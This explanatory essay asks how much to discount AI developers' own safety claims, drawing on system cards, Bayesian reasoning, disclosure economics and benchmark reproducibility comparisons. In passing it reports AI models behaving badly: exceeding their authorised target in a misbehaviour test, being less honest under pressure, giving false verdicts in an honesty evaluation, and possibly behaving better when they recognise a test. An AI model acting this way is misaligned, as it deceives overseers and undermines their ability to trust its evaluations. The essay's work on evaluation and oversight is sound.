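# How Much Should an AI Developer's Own Safety Claims Be Discounted?

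## What counts as a developer's safety claim, and what does it mean to discount one?

A developer's safety claim is a statement by an AI company about how much harm its model could do, or how well the company has guarded against that harm. These models are large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They now also work as agents that write and run code, browse the web and operate computers with little supervision. Before releasing a new model, developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic test, among other things, whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and whether it deceives the people it works for. The developers then publish the results.

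Much of what the public knows about the safety of AI models comes from their developers' own publications. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long, and in it the company says it ran most of the tests in-house. Anthropic also sells the models, so readers have to decide how far to trust a seller's account of its own product. That depends a good deal on the kind of claim the seller is making.

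### Scores, thresholds and conclusions

The Mythos 5.1 card has an example of each of the three main kinds of claim. (Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model. Fable has stricter protections and is on general sale, while Mythos is for vetted users.)

The simplest kind of safety claim is a measured score. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of multiple-choice virology questions that include images, while human experts averaged 0.221. It scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two longer tasks that involve designing the whole process of acquiring a pathogen, both above the 0.80 threshold Anthropic had set for a notable result. Anyone with the questions, the model and enough money could in principle rerun these tests.

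A judgement about a threshold is harder to check. A model reaches Anthropic's CB-2 threshold if it can stand in for the scarce experts whose absence is now the main barrier to developing novel chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic concluded, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 does not cross this threshold. Some of the evidence was worrying. In a 16-hour planning exercise about a crop disease, graders could not reliably tell the plans of plant-disease specialists from those of general biologists, and seven of nine participants thought the task impossible without the model. In a separate test of designing RNA sequences, the model matched the top performers in the US labour market. Other evidence was reassuring. Biology experts who tried to plan attacks with the model's help gave it a median of 2 on a scale where 4 means insight comparable to a world-leading expert, and reviewers complained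 of weak original ideas and of dose figures that proved to be guesses. No single number settled the matter, and Anthropic put more weight on the weaknesses.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) describes the process more bluntly in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the system card for the next model in the series: "A bunch of data is gathered, and then we vibe." Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that the newer model falls short of CB-2, but wanted to know what higher number would have changed the company's mind.

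Developers also announce that a model has reached a risk threshold. *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that OpenAI rated the model High for its ability to improve AI systems and Critical for cybersecurity. The case for safety then rests on the protections around the model. Anthropic makes this kind of argument about CB-1, a lower threshold that concerns known weapons. It treats its recent models as having reached CB-1 and claims that filters, access controls and other measures keep the resulting risk low.

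The broadest kind of claim is an overall conclusion. In the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model acting on aims its developers did not intend) as "low". Its previous rating was "very low", which it changed after disclosures about how its models had behaved during cybersecurity tests. Nobody can check such a rating by rerunning a test, so a sceptic has to examine the argument behind it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) sets out that argument as eight numbered claims, several with sub-claims.

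These statements appear in different documents. A system card, which a developer publishes with a new model, describes the model's tests and safeguards and can contain all three kinds of claim. A risk report is a developer's written argument that the risk from its models is at a stated level. Anthropic's covers all of its models at once and comes out on its own schedule. Thresholds such as CB-2 come from a safety framework, in which a company states in advance what it will test for and what it will do if a model reaches a given level. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. A developer that sells shares to the public must also describe its risks in securities filings, which are written for investors and can include threshold judgements and overall conclusions.

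### Who ran the test

A first-party result is a test result that the model's developer produced and reported itself. A third-party result comes from another organisation. Outside testers often rely on the developer for early access, technical help or money, and a test done with that support is a collaborative evaluation.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) is a good example of collaboration. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, received the model from OpenAI on 26 October 2026, about three weeks before the public release. OpenAI supplied several versions, including one without its biological safeguards, and suggested how to get the best performance from them. SecureBio kept control of its methods and published its own account. An ordinary customer could not have done this work, because OpenAI never released the unprotected version.

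System cards make it easy to confuse who wrote a test with who ran it. SecureBio helped to create the Virology Capabilities Test, but Anthropic ran it on Mythos 5.1, so the 0.58 is a first-party result. SecureBio itself ran the test on GPT-6.2 Astra in a collaborative evaluation and got about 61%. For the RNA task, Anthropic ran the model and sent its answers to the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics for grading. An outside grader removes one opportunity for a self-serving error but leaves others, such as the choice of set-up. OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 also mixes internal and outside work. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes its descriptions of an internal OpenAI test built on 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics, and of a simulated laboratory exercise by an outside firm, Sequitur Research.

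An outsider's involvement also does not mean that anyone checked the developer's work. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are AI developers, lists three things that outside assessors may do: confirm the developer's own tests, examine the same claim by a different method, or supply expertise and labour that the developer lacks. Only the first two involve checking the developer's claim.

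### Three things a discount can mean

To discount a claim is to let who made it affect how much one believes it. A reader might do this in any of three ways, which the 0.58 on the virology test can illustrate.

One way to discount a claim is to correct for an expected bias. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that the scores developers report on tests of dangerous knowledge are on average 0.05 lower than the scores outsiders report for the same models. A reader would then treat a developer's reported 0.58 as 0.63. This only works if the reader knows the direction and rough size of the bias.

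A reader who suspects that the number is off, but cannot tell which way, should leave the estimate at 0.58 and widen the uncertainty around it. Some widening is sensible even if everyone is honest. Anthropic recently updated the software it uses to run the virology test. Under the old version, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.56. Under the new one, Opus 5 scored 0.55 and Mythos 5 scored 0.59, which reversed their order. Anthropic does not regard these differences as meaningful. That seems right, but it also means that the second decimal place of such a score deserves little trust, whoever reports it.

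The remaining option is to accept the number but let it change one's beliefs less. A company might try several test set-ups and publish whichever result looks best. That result may be accurate, but the company would have had something reassuring to publish whether or not its model was safe, so the reader learns little from it.

These ways of discounting suit different claims. A score has a scale, so a reader can shift it or give it a wider margin. An overall conclusion such as "low" can't be moved by 0.05, so the reader mostly has to discount it by updating less. Threshold judgements fall in between. A reader can't adjust "not crossed" by a number, but can reasonably take it to mean that the model may be close to the threshold.

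### Which way to lean

A self-interested developer would want high numbers on some tests and low numbers on others. On ordinary capability benchmarks, which measure how well a model does useful work, the developer wants a high score. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether a model could help cause serious harm, a low score is reassuring. In a safeguard evaluation, which tests whether refusals, filters and other protections work, the developer wants the model to refuse a high share of harmful requests.

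OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, contains figures that a sceptic should question in opposite directions. It reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and a sceptic should wonder whether that is too high. It also reports that the model went beyond its authorised target in 0% of cases on a new test of misbehaviour, which a sceptic should wonder is too low. The comparison figure was 48%, for an earlier model running without its production safeguards.

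| Kind of test | Result that suits the developer | Direction to suspect | What a half-hearted test does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability benchmark | High score | Too high | Lowers the score and hurts the developer |
| Dangerous-capability evaluation | Low score | Too low | Lowers the score and flatters the developer |
| Safeguard evaluation | High refusal of harmful requests | Too high | Misses weaknesses and flatters the developer |
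| Misbehaviour test | Low rate of misbehaviour | Too low | Misses bad behaviour and flatters the developer |

The last column matters because a model's score depends heavily on elicitation, the effort testers make to get the model to show the most it can do. This includes building a good evaluation harness, the software that prompts the model, gives it tools, and collects and scores its answers. It also depends on how much money testers spend. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a cyberattack exercise in which the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, raised a model's allowance from 10 million tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) to 100 million. Performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the top of the range. A tester who had stopped at 10 million would have described a much weaker attacker. Developers have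 good reason to avoid underspending on capability benchmarks, where low scores would hurt sales, but on a dangerous-capability evaluation a low score makes the model look safer.

A developer acting in good faith can still under-elicit a model. Models with safety training tend to refuse dangerous questions, which lowers their scores, so Anthropic gave most of its human testers a "helpful-only" version of Mythos 5.1 with that training removed. Anthropic now suspects that this version was somewhat worse than the released model in the same respects that testers criticised, and those criticisms were among its reasons for deciding against CB-2. It says that it sees similar weaknesses in the released model, and that the problem modestly reduces its confidence. Any resulting error would make the model look less dangerous than it is, and the public knows about the problem only because Anthropic disclosed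 it.

Refusals also need care because a model that refuses many requests will look safe on a safeguard evaluation and, unless the tester corrects for it, on a dangerous-capability evaluation too. SecureBio therefore left refused questions out of its virology scores. With its separate biological filters off, an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1% of requests for help in evading the checks that DNA manufacturers run on orders. With the full set of production safeguards on, every version refused 100%. For a time, a developer could accurately have reported either figure, depending on which protections were on. After SecureBio reported the low figure, OpenAI supplied a new version that refused all of these requests even with the filters off.

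Sometimes it is hard to tell in which direction a developer's incentives would bias a claim. The GPT-6 Astra announcement includes a score of 100% on ExploitBench, a test of skill at exploiting software flaws. OpenAI had a motive to report a high score, because companies that defend networks will want to buy that skill, and a motive to report a low one, because the skill is also a reason to worry about the model.

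Where the direction of a developer's incentive is clear, it should limit the discount as well as justify it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that, when tested as an agent without its production safeguards, the model refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of any model the company compared. Anthropic had no obvious reason to make that figure look worse than it was, so it would be a mistake to discount it merely because it came from the developer.

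### How suspicious to be

Rumman Chowdhury, the head of the non-profit Humane Intelligence, summed up the case for a heavy discount in a 2024 keynote: "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves." Her remark appears in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), an account of a workshop on outside testing. With Mythos 5.1, Anthropic defined the threshold, chose the tests, ran most of them, weighed the results and decided on the release. Each step involved discretion, and Anthropic gains if the model ships. This can distort the outcome without anyone lying, because staff may search harder for flaws in a test when its result is alarming than when it is comfortable. Anthropic also says that its models have outgrown many of its automated tests of AI research ability. The largest factor in its judgement on that subject is now its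 own staff's experience of working with the model, and it has redacted many of its supporting measurements from the public version of its risk report, so outsiders cannot inspect much of this evidence.

Yet that same experience is also a reason to take developers seriously. Anthropic's researchers had used Mythos 5.1 in their daily work before its release, which gave them evidence no outside body had. Developers can also test many versions of a model during training, whereas SecureBio delivered its preliminary findings on GPT-6.2 Astra four days after first getting access. The Frontier Model Forum stresses that internal teams know their systems deeply and that few outside organisations can do such rigorous work. The Forum speaks for developers, but its point about access would hold whoever made it.

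Other people can also catch a developer's false claims. Once a model is on sale, they can run the public benchmarks on it, and the company will have to explain any scores that nobody can reproduce. Companies do correct themselves. Two days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic listed errors in it, including charts with the wrong model's name on them. The threat of exposure is much weaker for an overall conclusion, since a rating of "low" could be badly wrong for years before any event showed it. Candour is ambiguous evidence too. Anthropic volunteered that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than its other recent models. This may reflect a habit of openness, or it may be that an admission does a company little harm when the release goes ahead anyway.

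The two cases lead to different expectations, at least about scores. If self-grading biases the results, outsiders who repeat a developer's tests should consistently get less flattering scores. If better access and the fear of exposure keep developers honest, the differences should be small, and outsiders' scores should be more flattering about as often as less flattering.

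## How should a reader update on a result reported by an interested party?

Outsiders repeat only some of a developer's tests, so a reader often has only the developer's own result. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely the developer would be to publish the result if the model were safe, compared with if it were unsafe.

### What a published pass is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, turns this comparison into arithmetic. It is simplest to use with odds. A reader who thinks a model equally likely to be safe or unsafe holds odds of 1 to 1, and updates them like this:

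odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the model is safe, divided by the probability of seeing it if the model is unsafe. If safe models pass a hypothetical test 90% of the time and unsafe models pass it 30% of the time, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 90/30, or 3. Prior odds of 1 to 1 then become 3 to 1, which is a 75% chance that the model is safe.

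Now suppose that the developer may run three independent tests of this kind and publish any pass. A safe model passes at least one test 99.9% of the time, and an unsafe model does so 65.7% of the time. The likelihood ratio falls to about 1.5, and the reader's belief that the model is safe reaches only about 60%, even though the published pass is real and nobody has lied.

The missing results could have mattered a great deal, because an announcement of a single pass is compatible with either three passes out of three or one pass and two failures. With the same invented figures, a reader who saw all three results should be 96% confident that the model is safe in the first case and only 6% confident in the second.

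Readers seldom know how many attempts a developer made. A reader who thinks one attempt and three attempts are equally likely should average the two cases. A published pass then has a probability of about 95% if the model is safe and 48% if it is not. That is a likelihood ratio of about 2, which gives a 66% probability that the model is safe. The possibility of cherry-picking therefore justifies some discount, but a smaller one than proof of it would.

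A weak test can reduce the value of the evidence as much as omitting results does. Suppose the developer runs one dangerous-capability evaluation and publishes whatever it finds, but puts so little effort into elicitation that unsafe models pass 60% of the time instead of 30%. The ratio is 90/60, and the reader again ends up at 60%. Checking for omitted results is therefore not enough, because a complete record of weak tests is also poor evidence.

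A reader who distrusts the developer should lower the likelihood ratio, having already accounted for general pessimism about the model in the starting odds. If the reader thought the invented model only 10% likely to be safe, one honestly reported pass would raise that to 25%, and a pass the developer picked from three results would raise it to about 14%. Lowering the ratio further because the model seems dangerous would count that worry twice, since the 10% already reflects it.

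### The best of several scores

Publishing only the best of several runs also distorts scores. Repeated runs of a test scatter around the true value, and the standard error measures the typical size of that scatter. If the runs are independent and their errors follow the same bell curve, the best of 5 exceeds the true value by about 1.16 standard errors on average, and the best of 10 by about 1.54. If the standard error were 2 points, a developer that published the best of 10 runs would overstate its model's score by about 3 points on average. On a dangerous-capability evaluation, the lowest score is the most flattering, so publishing only that run would understate the model's capability.

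Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) describes the same effect in auctions for oil rights, where economists call it the winner's curse. Even if each bidder's estimate of the oil is right on average, the winner is usually one who guessed too high, and this error comes entirely from selecting the highest bid.

This effect grows slowly with the number of runs, so a reader who knows roughly how many a developer made can correct for it fairly well. But developers can also choose among prompts, harnesses and versions of the model, which may differ by much more than random noise, so the gain from choosing can be larger than these figures suggest. The best of ten runs also varies less from one occasion to the next than a single run does (its scatter is about 0.6 times as large), so a developer that always published its best run would have scores that looked reassuringly stable.

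### Correcting a score when the bias is uncertain

A simple model covers cherry-picking along with other reasons why a developer's score might lean one way:

reported score = truth + bias + noise

More test runs reduce the random noise in a score but not the bias, which pushes in the same direction every time. The reader can shift the score by the expected bias and widen its margin of error to account for uncertainty about that bias. The noise and this uncertainty add as variances (squared standard errors).

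Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer reports a score of 90 on a capability benchmark, with a standard error of 2 points. The reader expects such scores to be 3 points too high, give or take 4. The corrected score is 87, with a variance of 2² + 4² = 20. An outside group reports 84 with a standard error of 3, and the reader expects no bias in that score, so its variance is 9. The best way to combine the two scores is to weight each by one divided by its variance. The developer's corrected score then gets a weight of about 31% and the outside group's gets 69%, so the combined estimate is about 85.

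| Treatment of the developer's 90 (invented figures) | Developer's weight | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Take it at face value | 69% | 88.2 |
| Subtract 3 points only | 69% | 86.1 |
| Widen the uncertainty only | 31% | 85.9 |
| Subtract and widen | 31% | 84.9 |

Widening the uncertainty has a slightly larger effect here than subtracting the expected bias, so even a reader with no idea which way the developer leans should give the outside score more weight. Running the test more often would add little to the weight of the developer's score. Even eliminating the noise altogether would reduce the variance only from 20 to 16 and raise the weight only to 36%. Knowing the bias to within 1 point instead of 4 would help far more, raising the weight to 64%, which is why measured gaps between developers' and outsiders' scores are so useful.

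An outside evaluator with only a few days' access may under-elicit the model, and its score then needs a bias term of its own.

### What silence means

So far the reader has had to guess what a developer left out, but two economists argued that sellers of ordinary goods would, under certain conditions, leave out nothing. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a box of apples. Buyers can see that the box holds between zero and 100 apples, and they know the seller has counted them. The seller may stay silent or be vague, but may not lie. If the seller says "at least six", buyers should conclude there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If the seller says nothing, buyers should assume the box is empty. Any seller with even one apple therefore does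 better by speaking up, and every seller ends up revealing the true number, a process economists call unravelling.

Milgrom reached the same result with a salesman who holds several pieces of data about a product. He then considered a buyer who can take in only a few of them. The salesman shows the most favourable ones, so a sensible buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one shown. A mediocre result is therefore worse news when the seller had many to choose from.

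Applied to AI, this logic would let readers treat any missing safety test as a failed one, which would push developers to publish everything, but it works only if readers know what the developer could have disclosed. Grossman's buyers know that the seller has counted the apples, and Milgrom's can tell when the salesman is holding something back. Outsiders rarely know which tests an AI company has run, so they usually can't tell a developer that is withholding a bad result from one that never ran the test.

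A developer's silence is stronger evidence against its model when readers know that it ran the test. In the invented example, where safe models pass the test 90% of the time and unsafe models 30%, a developer might publish only passes. If everyone knows that it ran the test once, silence means the model failed, and a reader who began 50% confident that the model was safe should drop to 12.5%. If half of all developers never run the test, whether or not their models are safe, and the reader doesn't know whether this one did, the probability of silence is 55% for a safe model and 85% for an unsafe one, so the reader should drop only to about 39%.

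Disclosure can also do harm. A detailed account of what a model knows about pathogens could help an attacker, and details of how a company tests its models could help a competitor. These are good reasons for silence, but a company could also use them to hide bad results. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) models a sender who privately faces some cost of disclosing, which is in effect infinite if the sender has no information to disclose. A reader who sees no disclosure cannot tell whether the cost was high or the news was bad. Readers are in much the same position when Anthropic removes measurements from the public version of its risk report.

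Bertomeu and colleagues show, however, that full disclosure can survive these costs if very bad outcomes are common enough. Readers then rate silent senders so low that even senders with bad news prefer to disclose despite the cost. Readers of AI safety claims therefore have some power to encourage disclosure, provided they penalise silence.

The theory also assumes that someone can verify what the seller discloses. The number of apples in a box is easy to check. Grossman contrasts this with a doctor who announces, "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world", which nobody can verify because "best" is undefined. A benchmark score is closer to the apple count, and an overall rating of "low" risk is closer to the doctor's claim. For claims that buyers can't verify, Grossman's alternative is a warranty, in which the seller promises to pay if the product fails. A company could offer one for a model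 that leaks customers' data, but hardly for a catastrophe that would exceed its ability to pay.

### Whether readers are suspicious enough

Even where the other conditions hold, unravelling depends on readers assuming the worst when information is withheld. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News*, tested this in a laboratory game between a sender with private information and a receiver. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and they withheld more when they expected receivers to be more credulous. Their stated expectations about receivers were accurate on average. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence, at least without repeated feedback on their guesses. Readers of AI safety claims get very little such feedback.

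Selective disclosure may be a bigger problem than silence. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 414 students that closely resembles the best-of-three calculation. An urn was red or yellow with equal probability. In a red urn, 45% of the balls carried the letter A, compared with 10% in a yellow urn. The sender saw the urn's colour and some balls drawn from it, and could show the receiver one or three of those balls, depending on the version of the game. The receiver then estimated the probability that the urn was red. Receivers earned more when their estimates were accurate, while senders earned more when those estimates were higher.

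When the sender had drawn a single ball and showed an A, receivers put the probability of red at 0.82 on average, almost exactly what Bayes' rule gives. When the sender had 50 balls to choose from and showed an A, the average fell to 0.64. Receivers discounted the A because the sender had picked it, but not by enough. Fifty draws from a yellow urn include at least one A more than 99% of the time, so if senders always show their best ball, the correct probability is barely above 0.50.

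Real senders were less ruthless than that, so the correct guess was somewhat higher in practice. Receivers still adjusted too little. For messages of equal quality, they lowered their guesses by about 17 percentage points when the sender chose one ball from 50, but senders' actual behaviour justified about 26. When senders could show three balls, the cut was 28 points and should have been 43. These receivers knew exactly how many balls the sender had drawn, whereas someone reading a system card usually doesn't know how many tests, prompts and runs lie behind a number.

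Farina and colleagues also found that some senders passed up the chance to mislead. In the version with three balls chosen from 50, about 17% of senders tended to hold back flattering balls when the urn was yellow, at some cost to themselves. This is a reason not to assume the worst of every developer, though perhaps not a strong one, because the students were playing for about $30 each and a company with a model to sell has much more at stake. The experiment is more informative about disclosure rules. Senders who could show one ball out of 10 or 50 almost never stayed silent, so requiring them to show something would have changed little. A law that made developers publish some safety results, but let them choose which, would have the same weakness.

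Developers can also hide bad news in complicated reports. In *Complex Disclosure* (2021), another laboratory study, senders had to report the truth but could choose how complicated to make the report. They made it needlessly complex more than half the time, which benefited them because receivers made systematic mistakes with complex reports. Readers may miss what matters in a 200-page system card, even if the subject needs that length.

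Too much suspicion can also lead to worse decisions. In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026), participants could delegate decisions to AI systems from a pool that included some bad ones. Those who saw only an accuracy score, and not a second measure of quality, still avoided many of the bad systems and made better decisions than those who saw nothing. Participants who saw both measures used AI too little. They delegated only about 58% of decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time, and lost about 20% compared with full delegation. The scores were accurate and the researchers chose which ones to show, so the experiment did not test how people fare when the seller chooses. It does suggest that incomplete information is useful, and that readers would be wrong to disregard everything a developer publishes.

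### Admissions against interest

Selective reporting weakens good news much more than bad news. In the invented example, safe models fail the test 10% of the time and unsafe models fail it 70% of the time, so a failure has a likelihood ratio of 7 to 1 against safety. If the developer publishes only half of its failures, the probability of a published failure drops to 5% for a safe model and 35% for an unsafe one. The ratio is still 7 to 1, so the reader should give a published failure its full weight. By contrast, the ratio for a pass fell by half when the developer could pick the pass from three attempts.

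Relying on a developer's admissions against its own interest works as long as the developer is no more eager to publish failures for safe models than for unsafe ones. The admission must also clearly go against the developer's interest, and a high score on a hacking test such as ExploitBench does not clearly do so.

Montanari and Nunnari (2023), in *Audi Alteram Partem*, ran an experiment with a biased source that tells the truth when it knows it and otherwise reports whatever it would like to be true. An unfavourable report from such a source deserves more trust than a favourable one, which the source also gives when it doesn't know the truth. The participants tended to put too much trust in reports that fitted a source's bias and too little in reports that went against it.

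Businesses do volunteer bad news. Bertomeu and colleagues found that a substantial share of managers' forecasts of their companies' earnings were negative surprises. But an admission is better evidence about the flaw than about the discloser's honesty. In *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, a laboratory study, senders revealed more unfavourable information when they had two attributes to report on instead of one. They expected receivers to become more suspicious of anything withheld, especially if only one attribute was revealed, but receivers did not. A developer might likewise concede a modest failing in its model because it expects silence to look bad. Readers should believe the concession without becoming less wary about subjects the developer hasn't mentioned.

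### Two evaluators with the same mistake

Agreement between evaluators is strong evidence only if they could have gone wrong separately. Suppose two groups each run the invented test once and both report a pass. If their errors are independent, the likelihood ratios multiply to 9 and belief rises from 50% to 90%. If the second group's result always copies the first group's, because both use the same flawed method, the second pass adds nothing and belief stays at 75%. If the second result copies the first in half of cases and is independent in the rest, the combined ratio is about 4.4 and belief rises to 81%.

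For scores, statisticians measure the overlap in evaluators' errors as a correlation, which runs from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. With a correlation of 0.5, again an invented figure, two equally noisy evaluators give about as much information as 1.3 independent ones. Ten give about as much as 1.8, and no number of them could give more than two independent ones would.

Evaluators can share an error through something as small as the wording of a prompt. *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026) describes a test in which a language model plays a game that it can end by declaring a verdict. The model gave a false verdict in 18 of 59 games. When the researchers added one sentence to the opening instructions explaining which action completes the task, the count fell to 0 of 58, partly because the model declared a verdict in only 10 games instead of 43.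 The result comes from a single system, so the effect may be smaller elsewhere. But two laboratories using the original instructions would have agreed that the model often gave false verdicts, and a reader might have taken their agreement as confirmation.

Outside evaluators of AI models can share the same source of error in several ways. They may use the same published questions, as Anthropic and SecureBio did with the virology test. They may all receive the same helpful-only version from the developer, and if it is weaker than the released model, they will all underestimate the danger. The model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual, which would mislead both the developer and the outside evaluators. In such cases, a second evaluator who used new questions or a different version of the model would add more evidence than several who repeated the first one's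 work.

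## Do developers' benchmark scores match independent runs?

Developers' results are easiest to compare with outsiders' on capability benchmarks, because many of these benchmarks are public. Developers want high scores, so a self-serving bias would make their reported scores higher than those from independent runs.

### Eight models on one science test

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, compared developers' scores with its own on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 very hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. For each of eight developers, it took the best model it had tested and looked up the score in the developer's release paper, blog post or documentation. It then checked whether the two scores differed by more than chance would explain, treating its own score as the true one and its own standard error as the only source of noise.

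| Model | Reported score | Epoch's score | Gap | Epoch's standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 | 0.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 | 0.95 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 | 0.32 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 | 0.54 |
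| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 | 0.88 |
| Mistral Large 2407 | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 | 0.32 |

The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if only chance separated the two scores. Every model's p-value was well above 0.05, the usual cut-off for statistical significance. Epoch concluded that systematic overstatement is rare. It also checked whether developers had raised scores by having the model answer each question many times and counting the majority answer, and found no evidence of this.

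This is good evidence against large distortions, but the test was unlikely to detect small ones. With standard errors of 2 to 3.2 points, a gap had to reach about 4 to 6 points to be statistically significant. If every developer in the table had overstated its score by 3 points, most of the gaps would still not have been significant.

Pooling the models gives a more precise answer, but Mistral must be excluded because it published no GPQA score for its model. Epoch used another evaluator's figure that Mistral had endorsed, so that row compares two outside results. The other seven developers' scores are 1.1 points higher than Epoch's on average, and six of the seven are higher. If each score were equally likely to fall above or below Epoch's, six or more would fall above about 6% of the time. Noise in Epoch's scores alone gives the average gap a standard error of about 1.0 point, so by that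 measure the gap could easily be luck.

That calculation probably overstates the noise, though. Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on this test, so random variation in a model's answers would produce an error of less than 1 point. The rest of the error must come from which 198 questions are in the test, and the developers used the same questions. The seven gaps also vary less than they normally would if the errors were independent and 2 or 3 points in size. Based on the gaps' actual spread, their average has a standard error of about 0.4 points, so the developers' advantage of roughly one point looks real. Seven models is a small sample, and the difference doesn't necessarily mean that anyone cheated, since developers may know how to get the best results from their own models.

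For this benchmark, then, a reader could replace the invented 3-point bias in the previous section's worked example with a correction of about 1 point. Applying that figure to other tests, or even to other models on the same test, would be risky. Epoch's comparison included only one model per company, and Anthropic's was Claude Opus 4.1. For an earlier model, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond, while Epoch AI got an average of 55% over 16 runs, give or take 3 points. Epoch attributes the gap to different settings but could not identify which ones, because people who report scores often leave out the prompt and the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is.

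### How often two scores exist, and how often they disagree

Most published scores have no second result to compare them with. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) gathered 101,955 results for 5,816 models, each labeled by whether the developer or someone else ran the test. The results cover 49,865 model-benchmark pairs, and for 98.2% of them only one party had reported a result. On MMLU-Pro, a popular multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, 12 of 401 models had scores from both the developer and an outsider.

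For the other 1.8% of pairings, the researchers flagged scores that differed by more than 5% of the benchmark's scale, which is 5 points on a test marked out of 100. They give two rates of disagreement, 7.2% and 51.9%, which have different denominators. The 7.2% is a share of all the roughly 900 pairings with more than one party. The 51.9% is the share of "metric groups" in which scores diverged, 94 out of 181. In each metric group, more than one organisation had scored the same model on the same part of the same benchmark with the same metric.

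At most 181 of the 900 pairings can contain such a group, so the large majority seem to have had no two comparable scores and count as agreeing only because there was nothing to compare. The 51.9% is more useful, since it means that when two organisations publish comparable scores, the scores differ by more than 5 points about half the time.

That result doesn't measure how often developers exaggerate, because the flag doesn't account for which score was higher or for chance. Some flags also mark disagreements between outsiders. For example, Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, reported 20.9% for Llama 3.2 on MMLU-Pro, while the non-profit Arcadia Impact reported 61.8%. Llama 3.2 comes in several sizes, so they may have tested different models. Other flags may come from comparing different benchmarks. Software matched the benchmark names across sources, and when Reuel and colleagues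 checked a sample by hand, only 77.4% of the matches were correct.

Some large gaps do involve developers. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) lists two on MMLU-Pro, where companies' own scores differed from those on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard by about 18.5 points for Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and about 22 points for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. *When Models Meet Users* (2026), a study of discussions on Hugging Face, found 12 about benchmarks in its category of model comparisons. In about half of them, users were struggling to reproduce a reported score, often with the officially recommended settings. People seldom start a discussion to say that a score was right, so these discussions are weak evidence of how common the problem is.

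A difference in method can produce a gap of 20 points on a test with thousands of questions, but chance can't. Meta's figure, for instance, came from a test in which the model reasoned step by step before answering.

### Innocent reasons for a gap

The classic example of the same model getting different scores from different evaluation code is LLaMA 65B, a Meta model from 2023. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across dozens of subjects, it scored 63.7 with code from the benchmark's creators at Berkeley and 48.8 with another widely used evaluation program. Masters and colleagues attribute the 14.9-point gap to how the two programs worded their prompts and extracted the model's answers.

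Users asked why the score on Hugging Face's leaderboard was so far below the one in Meta's paper. In the forum thread *Why MMLU is so much lower than the results reported*, one user pointed out that Meta had used custom prompts without disclosing them. Another ran the test with HELM, a third harness, from Stanford, and got roughly Meta's figure. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* describes how the company then ran all three versions of the test on a set of models to settle the question. A reader who trusted Hugging Face's lower score and concluded that Meta was exaggerating would have been wrong.

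Even the same harness can give different results when it is run again. In *Every Eval Ever*, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) reran 14 HELM benchmarks on three models and compared the answers with Stanford's official records. On one benchmark, the rerun used different questions because the dataset's rows had changed order. On another, one model's answers in the official records were all empty and had scored zero, while the rerun produced real answers.

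Scores also depend on the grading rules. When Masters and colleagues regraded the same saved model outputs under different rules, scores changed by up to 20.9 points, and in some cases the ranking of leading models reversed.

The wording of prompts seems to matter less than it used to, at least on simple tests. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that Epoch ran gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, on GPQA Diamond with several prompts and temperatures. Scores ranged from 74% to 80%, which is within the noise for 198 questions. This may partly explain why developers' scores on that benchmark match Epoch's so well, since it involves little setup that could differ between them.

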